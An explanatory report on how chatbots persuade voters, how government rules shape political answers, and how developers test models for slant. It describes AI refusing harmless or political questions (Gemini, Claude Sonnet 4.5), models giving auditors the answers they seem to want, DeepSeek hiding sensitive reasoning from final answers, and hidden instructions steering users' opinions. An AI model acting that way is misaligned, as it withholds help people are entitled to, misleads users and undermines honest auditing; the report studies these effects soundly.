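The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model pushed to produce many claims may run out of well-supported ones. Training open models on earlier successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the loss of accuracy is avoidable.

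A developer could therefore steer opinion using only true claims, which fact-checkers would have no reason to flag. Rand said in a statement published by AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The one-sided findings about rent control are an example.

### Debaters, canvassers and the effect after ten months

A follow-up compared AI with skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants discussed a policy by text with either an AI model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by these amounts:

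- Ordinary people recruited online: 4.7 points
- The best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such people: 7.2 points
- Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions: 8.3 points
- The same debaters after practising against the AI: 9.7 points
- Professional fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them: 6.9 points

The AI models beat every group, by between 4 and 8 points. Their main advantage was the amount they could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

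Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. So the accuracy of a persuasive chatbot depends mostly on the people who train and instruct it.

The effect extended to small donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

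Most of the change in opinion faded. In the Science study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the follow-up again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point shift is still notable that long after one conversation of about 14 minutes, but the true figure could be as low as 0.4. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

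### Writing assistants with an opinion

The participants in these studies had agreed to discuss politics. People who use a writing assistant usually just want to finish a text, so experiments on these assistants come closer to testing influence that users didn't ask for. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The software gave the model a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

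People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side in a given sentence as people who wrote alone. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any help, so they did not simply accept its suggestions. Their opinions also shifted. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" because the influence comes from a model producing some opinions more often than others, rather than from a message someone wrote for an audience.

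Few participants recognised that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. The share was 30% among those who disagreed with the assistant's side and 10% among those who agreed with it. The assistant was far more one-sided than an ordinary product, with 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supporting the chosen side. A milder slant would presumably be even harder to spot.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants' views moved almost half a point toward the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of its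 suggestions shifted toward its position. About three-quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The same suggestions had less influence when presented as a finished text, so part of the effect comes from writing alongside the assistant.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for how people can change their views without giving up control. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. This resembles agenda-setting. Someone writing about the death penalty who sees a suggestion about cruel punishment may reject the wording but still write about cruelty instead of deterrence. The study did not test cause and effect, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

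In *Biased AI Writing Assistants*, telling participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote, did not reduce its influence. As in most of the persuasion experiments, people seem to have no good way of correcting for a slant, even when they know about it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings did reduce a biased AI's influence on people classifying images of tissue samples, but those participants could check each recommendation against the sample, which isn't possible with an opinion on the death penalty.

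### What a reputation for bias costs

One kind of warning does weaken a political chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried to change that belief in three rounds of conversation, with instructions to persuade but not to invent evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

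| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| AI systems may be biased in general | About the same |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus links between OpenAI's chief executive and the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced the effect by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86. Participants who saw it wrote more and argued back more, and they were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

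The warnings are a good example of framing. Their wording appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). Republicans read that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had criticised their party. All of this was true, and each selection made more people think ChatGPT was biased against their side.

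These results may explain why the warnings about writing assistants failed. The general warning in this experiment also had no effect, and only the warnings that named a political opponent worked. If that explanation is right, a developer's standard notice that its chatbot can make mistakes or may be biased would do little to reduce the chatbot's influence. A reputation for favouring one party would reduce it more, because it makes the chatbot less persuasive to supporters of the other party. Those are the people a developer with political aims would most want to persuade, and in the Nature study they were also the easiest to persuade.

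Anyone who wants to steer opinion therefore has a reason to look neutral. Musk's public complaints about "woke" answers and xAI's visible edits have probably made Grok less convincing to liberals than an equally slanted chatbot without that history, although DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only ChatGPT. Looking neutral is useful but not essential, since nearly three-quarters of the effect remained after the strongest warning.

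The warnings did not make people better at judging claims either. The model was instructed to be truthful, so participants who resisted it mostly kept beliefs that economists consider wrong. A politician who calls a chatbot biased can make both its accurate and its slanted answers less persuasive.

### From open persuasion to a quiet tilt

None of these studies directly measured what would happen if a developer quietly slanted ordinary answers. In the Nature and Science studies and the follow-up, researchers told the models to persuade, and paid participants spent several minutes on a single political question. The writing assistants' purpose was less obvious, but the researchers had made them strongly one-sided. Real users ask about politics only occasionally, can leave at any time and also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns.

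A subtle slant in a chatbot's answers would probably persuade people less in each conversation, because the chatbot would not argue for its position. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert arguments had far less effect than open persuasion. But a slant in a popular product would reach people who would never agree to debate a chatbot, and most of them would have no reason to be wary. Hackenburg and colleagues note that for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

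Some experiments have used models without instructing them to persuade, including one that used GPT-4o's default history summaries. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) summarises another, by Potter and colleagues (2024), which found that general-purpose models leaned toward the Democratic Party and that five exchanges with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences by 3.9 percentage points. This result shows that a model can shift preferences without an explicit instruction to persuade, but it doesn't show how often this happens in daily use, because the participants had joined a study and talked about politics.

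Developers can also influence campaigns without slanting the answers that ordinary users get. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if rival campaigns come to rely on the same few models, the companies that supply them could affect the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. If a model wrote fluent arguments for one side of a referendum but declined to help the other, the first side would have an advantage, even if both had paid for the same service.

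### Correcting false beliefs

The ability to persuade with facts is also useful. In the group that saw no warning, 34% of the people who had firmly held a mistaken economic belief abandoned it completely after three rounds of conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite research in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories and brought people closer to the scientific consensus on climate change. A follow-up to the conspiracy study found that the effect lasted at least two months. Few people have a patient expert to answer their particular objections, but a chatbot can do this at any hour.

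Whether a persuasive chatbot leaves people better informed depends on what it replaces, and much of what they would otherwise hear about politics is also selective. In the comparison with human persuaders, some models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were much less accurate. A chatbot that gives a voter twelve mostly accurate facts about immigration may inform them better than a campaign video would, even if it is worse than an hour with several good newspapers.

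The same method can spread false beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which models persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. People cannot easily tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so the benefit depends on someone choosing the right conclusion in advance.

That choice is fairly easy for a conspiracy theory with no evidence behind it, but harder for some of the beliefs in the economics experiment. One of the six statements was that the federal government should cut spending when it faces financial difficulties, as a household does. Economists can explain why a government's finances differ from a household's, but how much it should spend is partly a political question. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to persuade people of the view that academic economists hold on each topic, but left the model to decide what that view was.

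## Government rules on political content in AI

The economics experiment left GPT-4.1 to determine which view was correct. A government that regulates political answers can decide which views are correct, leave that decision to developers, or require developers to publish enough information for others to judge. The United States sets conditions for the models its agencies buy, and China sets conditions for models available to its public. The European Union and California mainly require developers to describe their training data.

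### Gemini's pictures and the American order

In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a German soldier from 1943 got images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-style uniforms. Requests for America's Founding Fathers had similar results. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Nothing suggests that Google wanted to falsify the history of Nazi Germany.

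President Trump signed an executive order on 23 July 2025 that used the episode as an example, without naming Google. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
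- Ideological neutrality: a model does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developer does not intentionally build partisan judgments into the answers.

The neutrality principle has a large exception. A developer may build in such judgments if the user asks for them or can readily find out about them, and it can satisfy the order by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The ban covers only intentional judgments, so a slant that a model picked up from a web crawl would not violate it. Most of the slant researchers have measured in chatbots seems to be of this kind.

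The case for the order is that the government is a customer, and customers can specify what they want. Government employees use these models for research and analysis, so a hidden instruction like the one behind Gemini's pictures could distort official work. People noticed the pictures because they were absurd, but they might not notice the effect of a similar instruction on a written summary. The order also states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

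### From the order to contracts

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The office told agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their procedures. The instructions expire after two years unless the office extends them, and they do not apply to national security systems.

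Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training, guidance for users and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. These documents could reveal deliberate bias in framing, particularly if it comes from the system prompt. They would reveal much less about bias in the choice of sources, since the training summary need not list websites. The public may not see the documents an agency receives.

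Agencies then wrote the principles into their own rules. The Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance to its contracting staff in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, took longer because companies and civil liberties groups objected to its drafts. The language on ideology changed repeatedly:

| Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|
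| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" |
| Budget office's instructions, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | DEI named again, and "commercial efforts" to comply |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | No explicit ban on ideological judgments, but "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |

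The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test a model with its own benchmarks and keep them secret. A contractor that broke the principles could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The draft also required systems that search the web to give links to their sources and relevant excerpts, which would have helped an agency spot a narrow choice of sources.

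Companies objected that they could not control models they had not made. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade association, which wrote that contractors that only operate or resell a model cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and a formal rulemaking is still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. It also capped a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order concerned, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors have seven days to report any material change that makes a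 model's answers substantially more biased.

The Defense Department has taken the opposite approach. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, for use as a primary criterion in buying AI. A comment in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* questioned what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. On 20 October the department sent its buyers standard contract language for the two principles, with wording they can adapt to each purchase. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) noted that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory.

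Neither the budget office's instructions nor GSA's clause sets a minimum score for models, so much depends on how officials judge individual products. The obvious test is Grok, which agencies can buy until March 2027 under a deal with GSA, according to Common Dreams' *GSA’s Grok Agreement Invites Chaos, Bias, and National Security Risks*, a critical press release. The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies asked the budget office to bar Grok. In a letter quoted by FedScoop, they wrote that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had confirmed that Grok's behaviour was what the order was meant to prevent. Public Citizen (2026) repeated the request in February.

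Grok's praise of Hitler is hard to reconcile with either principle. Its milder rightward tilt in 2025 is less clear, because xAI had published Grok's main instructions and the order permits partisan judgments that users can easily discover. A developer might therefore comply while instructing its chatbot to lean right or left, but only if it does so openly.

### Pressure on models sold to everyone

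The order covers only federal purchases, but developers usually sell agencies the same underlying model they sell everyone else. Training a separate one for the government would be expensive. If officials object to how a model discusses race, changing it for all customers may be the cheapest response. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and three other groups warned that undefined standards and the threat of cancelled contracts could push developers to adapt their models to an administration's political goals. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, expected the order to promote censorship and make information online worse.

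Trump's remarks at the signing support the critics' reading. He encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The remark created no legal duty, but a company hoping for contracts might take it seriously.

American law distinguishes between setting terms for what the government pays for and controlling what a recipient says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make American organisations adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for money to fight AIDS. The order applies only to federal purchases, which makes it less vulnerable to a similar challenge. A developer could also give agencies a separate system prompt and leave its public chatbot unchanged, although a prompt would not resolve every objection to the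 model's training.

Early evidence does not show that the pressure worked. In the autumn of 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and compared the results with earlier tests. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found no meaningful shift to the right in the mainstream chatbots except Grok. Grok moved right on only one quiz and scored as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

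Brookings ran its tests before the procurement instructions existed, and quizzes are a crude measure, so the study cannot rule out a later or subtler effect. It did find that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months after the order, refused political questions much more often than the previous version. Nothing shows that the order caused this, but refusing is an easy way to avoid accusations of bias, and a rule that penalises slanted answers more than unhelpful ones would encourage refusals.

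### "Core socialist values" in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must also prevent content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

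In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, turned these duties into numbers. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document includes these steps:

- Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a sample. If more than 5% of it is "illegal or unhealthy" information, the developer may not use the source.
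- People then inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the training data, of which at least 98% must pass. Software checks at least another 10% of the data against the same standard.
- Before release, the developer puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

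The 5% limit can rule out entire sources. If 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles criticise the Communist Party in ways that count as illegal, the developer must exclude the whole newspaper, including its reports on football and interest rates. The human inspection is stricter, since only 80 of 4,000 items (2%) may fail. The document also requires developers who use foreign material to combine it with domestic sources.

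The limit on refusals affects framing. The questions that a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so to pass, a developer needs the model to give acceptable answers on these subjects rather than avoid them. Official phrasing is the safest way to do that. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that China's internet regulator was also testing models itself, with many questions about sensitive politics and Xi Jinping.

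### What researchers found in DeepSeek

Refusals are the easiest effect to measure. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 political questions. DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. The Chinese models were also more restrictive than the foreign ones when the questions were in English. Chinese state news in the training data influences Western models much less in English, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

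Omissions are harder to see because the answer looks complete. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara compared the model's reasoning with its final answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing from the final answer or reworded there. The omitted material included references to government accountability and civic mobilisation.

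Huang and colleagues looked for official phrasing on less obvious subjects by turning 1,200 news stories into general questions without names, places or dates. A report on factory layoffs, for example, might become a question about the social effects of layoffs. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high answered each question in simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English, giving 7,200 answers in all. The researchers then used GPT-4o to check the answers for features such as official slogans, selective sourcing and dismissal of dissent.

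DeepSeek's answers contained substantially more Chinese state propaganda and anti-American sentiment than OpenAI's model's answers. The rates were highest in simplified Chinese, lower in traditional Chinese and close to zero in English. Some of the affected answers were about culture and everyday life. DeepSeek sometimes answered traditional Chinese questions in simplified Chinese, and its answers amplified official mainland terms already in a question.

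These labels need some caution. GPT-4o marked an answer as propaganda if it scored at least 1 out of 3 on any of five features, and in a pilot it was right only about 80% of the time. One person checked a sample of its judgments. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, so they have a stake in the results, but that does not explain the differences between languages.

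DeepSeek's English answers about China can still be biased, despite the low rate in English. In tests by Waight and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers strongly favoured Beijing. Those tests used questions that named Chinese leaders and institutions, unlike the questions that produced the low rate. The US government, which competes with China over AI, has also evaluated DeepSeek's models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025) found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

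None of these studies can separate the effect of the regulations from that of the training data or a company's own caution, but the regulations are the most likely reason for the refusals because they require models to refuse. They also affect people outside China who use DeepSeek's app or download its models, even though the Interim Measures cover only services offered in the mainland. This gives some support to the concern that American purchasing rules could affect other customers, although China's rules are far more demanding.

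Other developers can partly undo the effects of government rules on a model. In February 2025, Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions censored in China. Perplexity could do this only because DeepSeek lets anyone download and modify the model.

### What the EU and California make developers disclose

The EU and California instead require developers to disclose information about their training data, which does not require officials to define neutrality. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026.

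| | EU summary | California law |
|---|---|---|
| Web sources | The top 10% of web domains, by amount of content collected (fewer for small companies) | The sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad ranges | Number of data points, in general ranges |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright and remove illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |

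The EU's list could show that a developer had collected a lot of text from Grokipedia or a state broadcaster, but it would miss the scripted Chinese news that Waight and colleagues found on a machinery maker's site, because a domain name does not show who wrote the text. California's summary could be even vaguer, since a developer might describe a source only as publicly available web pages.

Neither law requires developers to disclose how much weight they give to different texts. If filtering and repetition favoured one frame, as in the tariff example, both summaries could still list the same websites as before. A developer could truthfully describe the filter as a way to remove low-quality pages. The summaries also leave out system prompts, the guidelines for rating answers and the pages that a chatbot looks up while answering, so they contain almost no information about framing. Researchers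 can use them mainly to decide where to look.

In December 2025 xAI sued to block even this much disclosure, arguing that information about its datasets is a trade secret and that California's law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to publish that information. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI has published Grok's system prompts, but a lasting change to Grok would be hardest for outsiders to find if it were made through the training data.

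The EU also bans some forms of manipulation. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

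A chatbot secretly instructed to give one party's supporters the wrong election date might meet these conditions. An accurate answer that opens with grocery bills almost certainly would not, because its effect on any reader is small, the harm is hard to demonstrate, and newspapers do much the same thing. The ban can apply to system prompts and retrieval as well as training, but it gives outsiders no information that would help them detect a violation.

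### Who decides what is neutral

Under the Chinese rules, officials define the permitted values and developers must follow them. The American order aims at neutrality, but DEI is the only ideology it names. Its definition of DEI includes distorting facts about race or sex, which nearly everyone would reject. It also includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are subjects of academic research as well as political terms.

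If an agency asked a chatbot why women earn less than men on average, one answer might mention working hours, occupations, motherhood and discrimination, and another might leave out discrimination. An official who considers discrimination an ideological explanation could mark down the first answer for "unsolicited ideological content", while an official under a different administration could mark down the second for leaving out relevant research. Either could claim to be defending neutrality, and the developer would learn which explanations to omit.

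Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but sees this danger in GSA's wording. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes her as saying that ideological content "could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but he thinks an administration could still use the words "accuracy" and "objectivity" to pressure a vendor.

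The order's two principles can also conflict. If training a model to be truthful can give it a left-leaning bias, an official may consider its answers partisan, and correcting the bias might make them somewhat less accurate.

A government can reduce its discretion by testing whether a model treats political sides consistently instead of judging the model's conclusions. Vought's instructions mention paired prompts on political topics, which can show whether a model gives the same help to both sides. Someone must still choose the pairs, but outsiders can check them if the government publishes them. GSA's first draft, by contrast, would have allowed a secret test whose results a contractor could not challenge on the merits.

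American companies had a chance to object before the clause took effect, and GSA removed much of the language that they and the civil liberties groups opposed. A company that still dislikes the terms can give up federal customers and keep selling to everyone else, whereas a developer must accept the Chinese government's terms to offer a chatbot to the public in China at all.

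## Testing chatbots for political slant

The American purchasing rules demand neutral models, but no accepted test could show which models qualify. Developers, journalists and researchers mostly use five methods:

| Method | What the tester does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Gives the model a political quiz or opinion survey | How the model answers ordinary, open questions |
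| Paired requests | Asks for the same kind of help from opposite political sides | Slant in answers to users who take no side |
| Ratings by people | Shows people the answers and asks which way they lean | Omissions that the raters don't know about |
| Ratings by AI models | Has a model score thousands of answers | Slant that the judge shares or misreads |
| Audit in real accounts | Sends questions through the accounts of actual users | Which part of the product caused a difference |

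### Questionnaires

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from questionnaires written for people. In the Political Compass Test, for example, the tester asks the model how strongly it agrees with each of 62 statements. This takes little effort and puts every model on the same scale. But few users ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of options, and giving a model a single score means assuming that its position doesn't depend on who is asking.

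Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for political slant and for sycophancy, the tendency to say what the user seems to want. When given no information about the user, all six models leaned left on the Political Compass and on two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center. The researchers then took the 500 Pew survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and checked whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

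| Who asked | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% |
| A university researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

One sentence therefore turned every model from left-leaning to right-leaning on these questions. By the researchers' main measure, the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Part of that difference arises because a model that starts at 75% can move only 25 points in one direction but 75 in the other.

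Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the usual test prompt implies a liberal user. When they asked the models to describe who was probably asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also predicted that this person wanted the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative. These results are suggestive, but a model that favours an answer may assume that the user wants it too. A model may also treat a user's statement that they are Republican as a request for a Republican answer. The experiment shows clearly that the score depends on who appears to be asking. It is weaker evidence that models lean left in tests because they give academics the answers they seem to want, and the researchers accept that the lean is real under the usual prompt.

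### Anthropic's paired requests

Paired requests test whether a model helps both sides equally well, whatever it would answer if asked for its own view. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks such as persuasive essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. One request in a pair might concern Democratic health policy and the other Republican health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were similarly detailed, helpful and well supported. Three full paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The scores for even-handedness were:

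- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97%
- Grok 4: 96%
- Claude Opus 4.1: 95%
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 94%
- GPT-5: 89%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 66%

Anthropic also measured how often answers acknowledged opposing arguments. Among the models it listed, the rate ranged from 31% for Llama 4 to 46% for Opus 4.1. Refusals were rare, at 3% and 5% for the two Claude models and 9% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none for rival models.

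Anthropic tested its own models using its own definition of even-handedness and its own requests. It had trained Claude to show the traits that the test rewards, and it used Claude as the grader. The Claude models ran with a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. However, two rivals scored higher than Claude, and Anthropic published the requests and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test.

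Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. It and Claude agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The models' agreement is reassuring, but they could share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement that matters for Llama 4's low score. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex and contested. Claude marked these pairs as failures because that answer didn't do what the user had asked.

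Most of the requests specify a side or a task, so the test measures prompted bias better than latent bias. A model can write equally good essays for and against the death penalty but give only the arguments against it when a user asks whether to keep it.

### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI instead varied how loaded the question was. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic. On immigration, the neutral version asked what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The most conservative version began "Our country is being invaded", and the most liberal one called border policy "racist". GPT-5 then checked ChatGPT's answers for five faults:

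- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as its own
- stressing one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

OpenAI found that one-sided coverage, which political scientists call emphasis framing, was among the three most common faults. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, and strongly worded liberal questions affected them more than strongly worded conservative ones.

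OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including recipes and code. If 1% of responses were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the rarity of political questions helps explain the low figure, but it didn't publish what share of questions were political. The estimate also depends on what GPT-5 treated as a sign of bias, which may not have included small shifts in emphasis.

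Like Anthropic, OpenAI used its own model to grade its products against its own guidelines. The test also left out web search, so it can't show whether ChatGPT chooses its sources fairly. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, calls the company "a leader in political bias evaluations" but gives no new scores.

### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions and classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. It reached the models through their APIs, without any information about a user, and limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments:

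| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers and Claude in 57%. GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its chatbot Arya as built on conservative principles, but Arya leaned left far more often than right.

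The test limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second argument, and few users would set such a limit. The result therefore does not show that 80% of ChatGPT's ordinary political answers are one-sided. But Gemini usually presented both sides within the same limit, so the limit can't be the only reason for GPT-5.5's result.

Claude's results differ sharply between tests. Anthropic rated its models at 95% and 96% for even-handedness in its April update, while the Post found that 43% of answers from a slightly later model contained only left-leaning arguments. Both results can be right, because Anthropic mostly measured whether Claude helps each side when asked, while the Post measured which arguments Claude gives first when a user asks a short question.

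Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder concludes that someone probably intervened on purpose. xAI's earlier edits make this plausible, and the Chalmers study also found Grok less favourable than its rivals to a third legal gender. However, a match with Musk's opinion does not prove that anyone instructed the model.

### People and models as judges

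Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured slant by asking the public to judge it. They showed 10,007 Americans pairs of unlabelled answers from 24 models on 30 political issues and collected 180,126 ratings. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Participants rated Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted.

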